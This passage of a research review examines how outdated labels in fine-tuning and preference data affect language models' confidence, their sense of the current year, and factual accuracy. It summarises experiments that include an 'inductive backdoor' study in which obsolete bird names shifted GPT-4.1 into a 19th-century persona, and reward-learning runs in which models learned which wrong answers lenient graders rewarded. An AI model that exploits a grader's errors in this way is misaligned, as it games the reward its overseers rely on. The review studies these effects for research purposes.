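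Much of the benefit also came from lowering confidence overall, regardless of which answers were affected. Spreading the same total reduction evenly over all the answers (last row of the table) achieved about 63% of the improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR. An even reduction can correct average confidence, but it doesn't show users that the anthem singer is a riskier answer than the tallest building.

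### What the 2018 systems leave open

T5 and DPR are old systems that answer in a few words, and neither was trained on preference labels. The only assistant Zhang and Choi tested was GPT-4, in May 2023. Their prompt gave the current date and a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. GPT-4 abstained on 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, but also on 79% of those whose answers had stayed the same, so it was too cautious under that prompt. The test counted abstentions and didn't measure calibration.

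The design also cannot separate the effect of expired labels from that of old source text. T5 had learned from a large body of text before it trained on the 2018 answers, and DPR used a copy of Wikipedia from the same year as its labels. Replacing that copy with one from February 2021 raised DPR's accuracy only from 17.1% to 19.6% and lowered its ECE from 0.43 to 0.37. Training on the old answers may have biased DPR toward them, or DPR may have picked the wrong name from the page, since newer Wikipedia articles also mention former office-holders. The study did not include a comparison with the same system trained on 2021 answers, which would help to decide between these explanations.

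The separation is even harder with current models. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the multiple partial cutoffs they found in some models may correspond to different stages of training. We can't tell from an outdated answer which stage of such a model's training it came from.

### Newer models and newer answer sets

Nobody appears to have repeated the before-and-after measurement of ECE on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest study, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), tested six models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. All six are instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow requests, and the largest has about nine billion parameters. The test set has 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners, with answers and their dates taken from Wikidata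 as of April 2026.

In the study, a model's confidence was barely lower, if at all, on facts that had changed since its cutoff. Measures based on output probabilities separated changed from unchanged facts with an average AUROC of 0.49 to 0.54. Classifiers that predict correctness or uncertainty from the model's internal activations reached 0.53 to 0.56.

A simple formula that makes no use of the model did better:

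probability of change = 1 − e^(−ρ × years since the cutoff)

where ρ is the number of times a year the fact changed before the cutoff. This is the constant-rate assumption behind the survival figures given earlier. It reached 0.71 on the 92% of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff. For the rest ρ is zero, and the formula does no better than chance.

The model was often confident even when its answer was badly out of date. Elbadry and colleagues found that when it named someone whose term had already ended by its cutoff, it was more certain than on the median correct answer 31% of the time, as measured by how concentrated its probability was. An alarm set to catch uncertain answers missed 55% of the outdated answers. The outdated names could have come from old web text or old labels.

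The models did hold some usable information about change, but it had little influence on their confidence. A classifier trained to detect change in their activations reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93. Pletenev and colleagues studied an easier question, whether an answer could ever change, and found a weak correlation between this and the model's uncertainty, from 0.17 to 0.35 in the eleven models they tested.

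These results support the premise that confidence stays roughly the same as facts change. They don't show that feedback labels are the cause, because Elbadry and colleagues tested no base models and didn't vary the labels. They also didn't report ECE, so their figures can't be compared with the increase from 0.13 to 0.26.

Work on models from 2026 has measured accuracy instead. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three recent benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with web search. When the researchers examined failures by GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found that some of the reference answers were wrong. Of these faulty answers, 76% were wrong because the right answer had changed since annotation, and another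 10% were no longer supported by their source pages. Expiry thus caused most of the reference errors they found, in benchmarks whose questions had been chosen because they were time-sensitive.

### No count of expired labels in open feedback data

For feedback data, no published audit appears to report how many labels are volatile or have expired in OpenAssistant (the project behind OASST1), HelpSteer, Tülu, WildChat or Chatbot Arena. WildChat and Chatbot Arena collect conversations between the public and various models, and Chatbot Arena users also vote between answers.

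Existing audits of feedback data look for faults other than expired facts. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) searches HelpSteer2 and Anthropic's HH-RLHF for contradictions, where annotators gave different scores to answers with the same flaw. *RLTHF* (2025) reverses human choices that conflict with a reward model's scores, much as Wang and colleagues did. Neither method would catch labels that expired together. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tracks changes over time, but in people's moral preferences rather than in facts.

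The expired share of a feedback set could plausibly be higher or lower than the 1 to 9% in the table of benchmarks, so those figures are a poor substitute. Much feedback concerns tasks such as rewriting an email, which may involve no volatile facts. But Pletenev and colleagues found that most of the factual questions they collected from chat assistant users had changeable answers, far more than the 10% or so typical of benchmarks.

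An audit would need a label date for every item. WildChat's largest public release covers April 2023 to July 2025 and records the time of each reply to the second, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). But it contains no ratings, so its replies could serve as demonstrations but not as preference labels. For a set without dates, the release date is only the latest possible label date, and the real one may be much earlier. SelfAware, for example, came out in 2023 but drew on question sets from 2016 to 2018.

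Auditors would next have to extract volatile claims from the answers as well as the prompts, since a reply about planning a holiday may quote a train fare that nobody asked for. They could then sort the claims by how long they are likely to stay true. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) offers a scale of twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never". A language model assigned the classes to 4,031 questions, and in a sample of 240 it agreed with human annotators 76% of the time. Sampling separately from each class and each year of labelling would keep the audit from missing rare, fast-changing facts.

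The auditor has to check whether each sampled claim was true on the date it was labeled and whether it is true on the day of the audit. Without the first check, the auditor can't tell an expired label from one that was wrong from the start. For a preference label, the auditor has to check both answers and judge whether the fact decided the labeler's choice.

Such an audit could be fairly small. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that HelpSteer2 has 10,000 prompts with two responses each and that HH-RLHF has more than 160,000 pairs. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of a set as volatile and 35% of the flagged items have expired, or 3.5% of the whole set. Checking 1,000 random items would measure that share to within about 1.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Checking 400 flagged items would narrow the margin to about 0.5 points, provided the classifier had missed no expired items.

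The remaining 600 checks should go to unflagged items, because that group is nine times larger and even a low rate of missed claims would matter. If none of the 600 had expired, the auditor could conclude that missed items add at most about 0.45 points to the total. Lookup errors would add to both margins. At the error rate Jiang and colleagues found, automated search alone would wrongly mark about one in ten current labels as expired, so people would need to confirm each apparent expiry.

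## Experiments on dates in fine-tuning data

An audit could count the expired labels in a feedback set, but measuring their effect on a model requires a training experiment. A model's confidence in an old answer may depend on which year it treats as the present. A model that behaves as though it were 2023 may name a 2023 office-holder without hedging. Demonstrations could train a model to treat a certain year as the present, either through the years they mention or through names and facts from a particular time. Researchers have tested these two kinds of cue separately.

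### Two probes for the current year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses two probes to find which year a language model treats as the present. One relies on verb tense. After the words "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was" or "were", and after "In 2060 there", with "will". The tense-implied year is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" together are more probable than "was" and "were" together.

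The other probe has models state the year directly. Fine-tuned models answered ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?", and base models completed ten openings such as "Today, the year is". The stated year is the average of the answers, and confidence is the token probability of the year the model produced.

The tense-implied year comes from pretraining text. In 13 base models, it differed from that text's end date by 0.85 years on average. The Allen Institute pretrained OLMo 2 on a large web collection and then on a smaller, curated one. Between the two stages, the tense-implied year of the one-billion-parameter version rose from 2021 to 2023. The researchers also counted which verb forms followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training text, and the year implied by those counts rose from 2020 to 2024. Later training left the model's tense-implied year roughly unchanged.

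### The stated year before and after fine-tuning

The results for the stated year were different. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of the answers across the ten prompts. 1B and 7B are versions of OLMo 2 with one and seven billion parameters.

| Model | Stated year | Spread in years | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, before fine-tuning | 2011 | 15.0 | 6.1% |
| 7B, before fine-tuning | 2016 | 3.8 | 5.7% |
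| 1B, fine-tuned by the Allen Institute | 2023 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 7B, fine-tuned by the Allen Institute | 2023 | 0 | 52.5% |
| 1B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 2023 | 0 | 47.5% |
| 1B, fine-tuned without years | 2021 | 0 | 19.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning on a version of the Tülu 3 demonstrations, both models gave 2023 every time. That was also the most common year in the fine-tuning data, counting phrases of the form "In 2023". In the pretraining text, the most common year was 2008 or 2010, depending on the stage.

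The answer "2023" became wrong on 1 January 2024, before the Allen Institute fine-tuned these models, so fine-tuning made them more confident in an already outdated answer. The size of the increase is harder to interpret because the base models answered different prompts from the fine-tuned ones, and some of those prompts open a story that could take place in any year.

OLMo 2's pretraining text ends in December 2023, so the answer may not have come from the demonstrations. To test this, van Adrichem and colleagues removed every demonstration that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data, and fine-tuned the 1B model on the rest. The model then answered 2021 on all nine prompts that produced a year, with 19% confidence. Fine-tuning without years was therefore enough to make the model settle on one answer. With the years left in, it answered 2023 with 47.5% confidence.

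The comparison is imperfect because the filter also removed demonstrations with large numbers that were not years, and the filtered set was smaller. The filter did not remove every clue about time. A demonstration that names a recent product or a head of government indicates roughly when it was written, even if it contains no digits. The study does not establish whether 2021 came from such clues or from pretraining.

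### Shifting every year by the same amount

In eight further runs, the researchers kept all the demonstrations but shifted every four-digit number up or down by a constant. They did not change names or events. In the run that subtracted six, a demonstration stating that Olaf Scholz took office in 2021 would have had its date changed to 2015.

| Shift in years | Target year | Stated year | Tense-implied year |
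|---|---|---|---|
| −35 | 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| −18 | 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| −15 | 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| −6 | 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| +6 | 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| +18 | 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| +35 | 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
| +200 | 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

In every run, the year the model gave as current followed the altered dates to within one year, even though the surrounding names and events still belonged to the original period. This is strong evidence that dates in demonstrations determine what a model gives as the current year.

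According to the paper's summary, fine-tuning failed to shift the tense-implied year, which matched its target in one of eight runs. However, the paper's figures show that the year did move with forward shifts of 6, 18 and 35 years, though the last two movements look superficial. The researchers scored how well a model's tenses fitted the target across all the years from 1900 to 2250, with lower scores being better. A model that gave past and future equal probability in every year would score 0.69, while the runs aimed at 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52. In those two runs, the point where the tense first changed had moved, but the model's use of tense as a whole did not fit the new year.

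Old feedback contains old dates, so the backward shifts are closer to expired labels. All four moved the stated year exactly to the target, but none moved the tense-implied year below 2020. The smallest shift was six years, so the experiment doesn't show how a model responds to demonstrations that are one or two years old.

### A date in the system prompt

Developers often tell an assistant the date in its system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with every year from 1900 to 2250. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 1B model stated the year it had been given in 50.7% of cases. To teach it to use the date, they then fine-tuned it with "The current year is 2023" in the system prompt. This raised the figure to 94.6%, including years that had never appeared there during fine-tuning.

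The tense-implied year matched the year in the system prompt in only 1.7% of cases and was always between 2019 and 2030. Larger and newer models did not reliably close the gap. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and 4B both always stated the year in the prompt, but their tense-implied years matched it in 53.3% and 0.6% of cases, respectively.

The two senses of the present also seem to depend on different parts of the network. In the 7B model, the researchers found a single direction in the internal activations that helps control tense. Copying its value from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another could switch the verb from past to future. They found no comparable location for the stated year. When they edited the 1B model's weights to change its links between years and tenses, the tense-implied year came within six years of the target in all eight trials, but the stated year stayed at 2022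 or 2023.

A model can therefore answer "2026" when asked for the year and still write about 2025 as if it were in the future. A correct answer to "What year is it?" is poor evidence that the model's other answers take the date into account. Similarly, demonstrations from 2023 could lead a model to give 2023 as the current year without changing which facts it recalls.

Neither probe tests whether a model that states a different year also names a different chancellor. The network processes the tense association similarly to factual recall, and the association resisted the system prompt. The link between an office and its holder might resist it as well, but this is an inference. Other researchers have trained models to answer as of a chosen year, which tests the link more directly.

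A smaller test in the same study did use changing facts. The researchers asked models for the most recent holder or host in 18 recurring cases, including the German chancellor, with three wordings each. They counted an answer as current if it was right for about 2023. Base models gave a current answer to 4% of the prompts and a real but older one to 81%. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the time, and the share of current answers was 25%. On these questions, fine-tuning was accompanied by more abstention and a higher share of current answers, whereas false confidence would produce the opposite. The researchers did not record confidence or vary the age of the demonstrations, and they again gave base and fine-tuned models different wordings.

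### Obsolete bird names

Shifting the years changed the dates in the demonstrations but not the facts. An earlier experiment did roughly the reverse. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 demonstrations without dates, repeated three times. Each prompt asked for a bird species, and each answer was a name used in the 19th century but not today. The names, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk", came from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838).

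The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the 19th century. It gave 38 as the number of US states and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Training on the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia had a similar effect, and the model behaved as though it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

The answers don't point to one year. The United States had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, but only 26 in 1838. Betley and colleagues allow for this by using "19th-century persona" to mean a collection of behaviours and characters that share an era but need not form one consistent person.

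Their explanation compares how probable the training data would be with different kinds of assistant. A modern assistant would almost never answer only with obsolete names, so the data are far more probable if the assistant belongs to the 19th century. But the data would be equally probable if the assistant were old-fashioned only about birds. To explain why GPT-4.1 didn't become that assistant, they suggest that fine-tuning favours simpler changes. Pretraining text contains many 19th-century writers and none who are old-fashioned only about birds, so the network should represent the general persona more readily than the special case. They present this as an explanation after the fact and offer no general way to predict which datasets will have such effects.

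This result supports the broad hypothesis about expired labels described earlier. Outdated answers on one topic changed answers on topics that the demonstrations never mentioned, even though no demonstration gave a date. Other experiments have traced how far the effects of plainly wrong labels spread, but the bird names more closely resemble expired labels because each was once accepted.

### Repetitions in other models

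The effect has been weaker in open-weight models. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B on the same 208 names, asked ten general questions and had a language model judge the answers. With 600 demonstrations of obsolete names, at most 10% of the answers showed a 19th-century persona. With 5,000 demonstrations the rate was at most 4.9%, whether all the names were obsolete or all were still in use. Obsolete names alone therefore had little visible effect, although the models could adopt the persona, since other training conditions in the study produced it in more than 70% of answers.

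Data other than bird names can also make a model answer as if from another era. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for ordinary-looking sets of about 150 demonstrations that would produce one of eight chosen behaviours. One of these was answering as if from the 19th century or another past period. They ran the search on a small Qwen model that never answered this way before fine-tuning. Of the sets they found for this behaviour, 85% also produced it in all five other models they tried.

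That success rate does not show how often everyday feedback data would have the same effect, because the search selected data that had it. The researchers counted any statistically significant rise above a model's normal rate as a success, and the rates across the eight behaviours were often modest. Some sets did not reproduce their effect when the researchers fine-tuned on them again.

It is uncertain how stable such a persona is. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) put 175 questions to other narrowly fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, 20 times each. When asked who it was, a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself, while the original GPT-4.1 gave one. When the researchers mixed harmless data into another narrow training set, the model's answers became as consistent as the original's. They did not test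 the bird-name model, but if its answers vary in the same way, a single answer of "38 states" would be little evidence of how consistently it answers as if it were in the 19th century. Most feedback sets are also mixed, so experiments with narrow sets probably overstate how much feedback data would disturb a model.

Fine-tuning can also make a model answer as if it were from another era, with little change in how it internally represents truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B separately for each of 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin, using 300 answers in character. They applied a truth probe, a simple classifier that separates true from false statements using the network's internal activations. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, scores for claims that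 people of the period believed but that are now known to be false rose by only 0.05. When challenged on such a claim, the model defended it 14% of the time.

The comparison is indirect because those models had explicit characters to play and the bird-name model did not. But it suggests that outdated demonstrations may change a model's answers while leaving its newer knowledge in place. Elbadry and colleagues' finding that activations contain usable information about changed facts is consistent with this.

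### From two centuries to two years

The explanation that Betley and colleagues give for the bird names also suggests that an expired label should have a similar effect to the extent that an older assistant would predict the demonstration better than a newer one would. If the older assistant would predict it no better, the label should have no such effect.

Suppose a model's pretraining text runs to late 2025 and covers Friedrich Merz's election. The model would name Olaf Scholz as chancellor with probability 0.9 if it were answering as of 2023, and with probability 0.1 if it were answering as of late 2025. By this reasoning, each demonstration that names Scholz multiplies the odds in favour of 2023 by nine. A demonstration about the symbol for gold leaves the odds unchanged, and one that names Merz shifts them towards 2025.

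The label from 10 March 2025 would have no such effect on a model with a January 2025 cutoff. Scholz was still in office at the cutoff, so the model would already predict the label from its most recent knowledge. The reasoning therefore applies mainly to feedback older than the pretraining text, such as the 2023 conversations on which Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B.

Even then, the effect would be far weaker than in the bird-name experiment, where every answer was obsolete and the gap was almost two centuries. In the benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues re-checked, fewer than a tenth of the answers had expired. Assistants from 2023 and 2025 would also give the same answers to most questions, so most demonstrations would fit either year. Explicit dates may have more influence than expired facts in such a set, since OLMo 2's stated year followed explicit dates closely.

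Neither experiment measured calibration on facts that had changed, so the effect on confidence can only be estimated. Suppose that 2023 feedback moved a model's effective present from January 2025 back to mid-2023, and that its confidence on volatile facts stayed at 0.90. With the rate of change used earlier, 0.25 a year, the survival formula gives an excess confidence of about 0.52 in November 2026, compared with 0.34 without the shift. This is close to a worst case, since tense-implied years hardly moved backwards. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one model on the same questions, one with answers from 2023 and the other with answers from 2025, and compare their confidence on volatile facts that neither set covers.

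## Experiments on how far a wrong or unfamiliar label spreads

Researchers have run related experiments with labels that are wrong or that state facts the model never learned. These experiments measure whether training on one question changes a model's answers to others, which is where the narrow and broad hypotheses differ. They did not examine expired labels separately.

### Rewards for single answers

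Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Each of the 814 runs used reinforcement learning on 750 training questions. An answer received 1 point if a grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" received 0.5. Answering therefore scored higher on average than "I don't know" only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each trained model then answered about 750 new questions.

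The runs differed mainly in the grader. Some used an answer key, and others used a second language model as a judge, which gave the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers set the minimum probability for accepting an answer, so the same judge could be lenient or strict. In further runs, they inserted the grader's errors by hand.

Models learned which wrong answers earned a point on training questions, but this hardly carried over to new questions. One grader accepted a fixed 35% of all possible wrong answers, picked by a formula unrelated to their content. After training, it accepted 83 to 85% of the models' wrong answers to training questions, but only 35 to 36% of those to new questions, about the rate expected by chance. Real judges showed nearly the same pattern. A judge accepted its own model's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on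 training questions but only 3 points on new ones.

The models were memorising particular answers. The comparison covered wrong answers that the untrained model gave in 2 to 7 of 32 attempts. When the grader rewarded such an answer, it became the trained model's final answer in 26% of cases for Qwen and 21% for Llama, compared with 0.5% when the grader did not reward it. Memorisation also depended on seeing the same question repeatedly.

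### Twelve verdicts on former capitals

The effect of verdicts on a whole kind of question spread much further. One set of 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, and the untrained models answered 12 of them correctly. Yue and Vance set the grader's verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and changed nothing else. They then asked the models for the capitals of 270 other former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Before training, Llama had answered 187 of these questions correctly and Qwen 149. The table gives the share of those correctly answered questions to which the trained models replied "I don't know".

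| Grader | Correct answers rejected, of the twelve | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 5% | not run |
| Moderate | 12 | 90% | not run |
| Strict | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Strict | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Strict | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Strict | 12 | 97% | 76% |

The moderate grader was as lenient overall as the answer key, while the strict one accepted about 35% of the untrained model's answers. Each figure averages only two or three runs, but with the moderate grader the individual results did not overlap, ranging from 0 to 13% with all twelve accepted and from 79 to 100% with all twelve rejected. The models still named the capitals of present-day states. Their overall abstention rate barely differed, at 8% and 6%, so a developer monitoring only that rate would miss the change.

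Training changed whether the models answered but left their knowledge of the capitals mostly intact. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", models trained with strict judges gave the right answer for 95% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of the capitals they had declined to name.

A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges rejected largely the same answers.

### From capitals to chancellors

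By analogy, a single expired label naming Scholz would probably stay local, as the narrow hypothesis predicts. Consistent treatment of office-holder questions is more likely to spread, because a model can recognise these questions from their wording, as it can questions about a former state.

But the wording doesn't reveal whether a particular label will expire. Yue and Vance tested a similar distinction by having a grader reject right answers either in recognisable kinds of question or at random. When it rejected most of the right answers to eight recognisable kinds, 77 to 87% of the effect on training questions carried over to new ones, compared with only about 4% when it rejected answers to a random half of the questions of every kind. To the model, the offices that later changed hands would be much like a random selection, so it would mainly learn from how annotators treated office-holder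 questions in general. It may still be able to partly distinguish these offices, since Elbadry and colleagues found usable information about changed facts in models' activations.

The effect also depended on how consistently correct answers were rejected. Rejecting 80% of the correct answers to one kind of question raised abstention on new questions of that kind by 39 points, but rejecting 50% raised it by only 10. If the same holds for dates, a model trained on data in which half the answers about office-holders include a date may not learn a clear habit of including one.

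The form of an answer also spread. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers, even wrong ones, led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Leaving out the date is also a matter of form, so it might spread in the same way, but the study did not vary dates or hedges.

### Lenient graders and too many answers

The capitals show a learned refusal, the reverse of false confidence. The evidence on overconfidence comes from lenient graders. At its default setting, a judge based on Qwen3.5 9B accepted 33% of the untrained Qwen model's wrong answers and 49% of Llama's. After training with this judge or with the answer key, the models gave these replies to new questions:

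| Model | Grader | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Answer key | 52% | 10% | 38% |
| Qwen | Lenient judge | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Llama | Answer key | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| Llama | Lenient judge | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Lenient grading seems mostly to have failed to teach caution. Models trained with the lenient judge scored about as well on these questions as before training. On 2,569 further questions, mostly about more obscure subjects, Qwen's score fell from 40.1 to 34.3 out of 100 and Llama's from 32.6 to 31.1. Training with the answer key raised both scores to about 50. Lenient grading may also have removed some caution the models already had.

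This over-answering depended more on how many wrong answers the judge accepted than on which ones. With a random grader that had the same error rates, models abstained on new questions at almost the same rate. Yue and Vance also found some sign of a more selective effect. On one question set, in 18 of 20 pairs of judges, models answered more often where their own judge would have accepted a wrong answer and the other judge would not. A habit of answering a certain kind of question too readily can therefore spread, but the evidence is weaker than for refusal.

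Grading with an expired answer key would mark outdated answers correct. With the rates in the earlier example, 0.90 accuracy at the start and 0.25 changes a year, accuracy on volatile questions drops below one half after about 2.4 years. From then on, "I don't know" would score higher on average than the old names under a current key, but the old key would still mark those names correct.

The same outdated answer key could have the opposite effect on a newer model, because its correct, current answers would be marked wrong. If this happened often on questions about office-holders, the model could learn to decline those questions, as happened with the capitals. Whether an expired key leads to overconfidence or refusal might depend on whether the model's knowledge is older or newer than the key.

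These findings come from small models and answers of a few words, and the study did not measure stated confidence. Training included a penalty that kept each model close to its original behaviour. Without the penalty, far more answers to new questions changed. In one such run, a smaller model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

### Training on facts the model lacks

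Replacing "Scholz" with "Merz" in an expired label can make the label newer than the model's knowledge. The main evidence on the harm this causes comes from Gekhman and colleagues.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a Google model, PaLM 2-S, on questions about facts from Wikidata. Before fine-tuning, they put each question to the model 170 times and classed the fact as unknown if it never answered correctly. They then varied the share of unknown facts while keeping the size of the training set fixed. Unknown facts could be old but obscure, as well as newer than the model's training cutoff. Many refreshed labels would probably count as unknown, though a model might sometimes guess the name of a new office-holder.

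The unknown examples reduced accuracy mainly late in training. Accuracy on a validation set peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the unknown examples too. By then, a model trained only on unknown facts had dropped from 37.5% to 25.8% accuracy on new questions. Its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

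Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a fitted line:

accuracy in % = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. Suppose a developer refreshes the 3.5% of labels that had expired in the audit example. If the model knows all the old answers and none of the new ones, and learns every label, the formula predicts a loss of 0.035 × (7.3 + 8.3), or about 0.5 points, on other questions. If half the set needed refreshing, the loss would be 7.8 points. If results from one model and short questions carry over, refreshing would do little harm in a general feedback set but serious harm in one devoted to current affairs.

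Training on unfamiliar facts also reduced accuracy on other kinds of question. On seven types of fact that did not appear in training, the two coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0, so the effect was a little over a third as large. For example, learning unfamiliar facts about where places are could reduce accuracy on who founded a company. These results support a broad effect of unfamiliar labels on accuracy, but they do not show an effect on calibration.

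*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that, after a model learns new facts, it gives the names in the answers a higher probability even in unrelated contexts. A model trained on "Merz" might therefore give that name more probability where it doesn't belong. The paper also describes evidence that models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses they learned for unfamiliar training examples. If those responses were plain names, the model would tend to produce a plain name again.

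### Why new facts damage old ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* repeats the experiment on newer models and measures the damage by how much the models forget. The training set contained 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model already knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

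To test the interference explanation, the researchers made four sets of 10,000 invented places, with names ranging from code-like strings to recombined names of real cities. The more closely the model's internal representation of the invented names resembled that of real cities, the more it forgot about real ones. The losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. Their mathematical account treats each fact as a link between a subject and an answer. To a first approximation, training on a new fact changes the scores for an old subject as follows:

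change in an answer's score = push from the new answer × overlap between the new and old subjects

If this account is right, training on a new German chancellor should disturb the model's answer about the Austrian chancellor more than its answer about the symbol for gold, so the effect would spread mainly among similar subjects. However, the experiment added invented places, whereas a refreshed label changes the answer for a subject the model already knows.

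The researchers also reduced forgetting by training the model on known facts for one pass, freezing a copy, and then penalising later versions for departing from the copy's output probabilities. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. When they trained on 15,000 ordinary demonstrations from Alpaca, a public instruction set, accuracy on known facts fell 1.7 points from its peak with the penalty and 7.4 without it. This might make refreshing safer, but the study did not single out facts that replace an older answer, and for those the frozen copy would favour the old answer.

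### Matching demonstrations to what the model knows

Becker and colleagues kept the training method the same and changed the demonstrations. They split the answers in OASST1 into separate claims, wrote five questions about each claim, and had the base model answer every question twice. They counted a claim as known if the model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. Another model then rewrote each demonstration without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

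The rewritten data made Qwen 3 4B more accurate but less informative. When the model was asked to write biographies of 500 people, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36% to 56%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561 and refusals rose from 4 to 252. The model also declined some harmless creative-writing requests.

In a more controlled test, Becker and colleagues varied which factual claims they kept in the training demonstrations, while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. In the resulting biographies, 51.8% of claims were supported when all the training claims were known, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Training on half unknown claims was therefore about as harmful as training on only unknown ones. The demonstrations with only known claims were somewhat longer, and the researchers did not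 control for this.

This method would keep an expired claim and delete the current one, because a base model with a January 2025 cutoff would consistently name Scholz and probably not Merz. The other method keeps the model's own claims only if Wikipedia supports them. With an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, it should remove Scholz, but it could not add Merz. It also improved the biographies less, raising the share of supported claims to 42%.

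*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) also suggests that familiarity can matter more than accuracy. The researchers trained models either on reference text or on the models' own text. The best results came from filtering the models' own text with a classifier that used internal activations to predict whether each claim was true. In biographies written by a Mistral 7B model, 55% of claims were supported after training on reference text and 77% after training on the filtered text, even though the filtered text was less accurate. The study controlled for the length of the training texts.

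An expired label that matches what a model has already learned might therefore harm its other answers less than a correct label that is new to it. The expired label would still be wrong about its own subject, and none of these studies measured whether it makes the model overconfident about other facts that change over time.

### When a refreshed label fails to replace the old fact

Refreshing may also fail to correct the answer it was meant to correct. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested models on their training examples after fine-tuning. Each example was turned into a multiple-choice question and counted as unlearned if the model chose correctly in fewer than 20% of repeated attempts. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the examples were unlearned.

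Conflict with pretraining was one of five causes they identified. They looked for examples where the base model gave high probability to an answer that contradicted the label, and found that these errors tended to resist correction. As a remedy, they continued pretraining on documents about the disputed facts before fine-tuning again. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points on four benchmarks. The gain is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the documents also gave the model more information about the answers.

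A refreshed label creates this kind of conflict, though Xue and colleagues did not study outdated facts separately. A model that has read years of text about Chancellor Scholz may keep naming him even after seeing a few demonstrations that name Merz.

### Refreshing, removing or softening the label

Developers can replace all the answers in a dataset without checking whether the model they will train knows each fact. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, used a public set of user questions from April to August 2023 whose original answers had been replaced with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a later model. Replacing answers this way can update expired facts, but it can also introduce facts that an older base model never learned.

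Xu and colleagues' own method keeps each label but limits how strongly the model learns it. For claims with weak factual support, it adds a penalty based on −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the label's next token. The unweighted penalty is 3.0 at a probability of 0.95 and 0.8 at 0.55, so it mainly discourages high confidence. They report better results on factual tests. They based the penalty on how well other information supported a claim and did not consider how soon the claim might expire.

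Another option is to replace unfamiliar answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set in which half the facts were unknown. At the best stopping point, the model answered 59% of new questions and got 62% of those right. Over all questions, the replacement cut wrong answers from 57% to 22%, but it also cut right answers from 43% to 36%. The capitals experiment suggests that the model might also decline to name office-holders who had not changed if a developer replaced most office-holder labels this way.

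Removing the label avoids teaching the model either an unfamiliar fact or a refusal. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, removing unknown examples did not reduce accuracy, and it prevented most of the damage from long training. But removing an expired label would leave in place the old fact the model learned in pretraining.

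## Experiments on preference training and stated confidence

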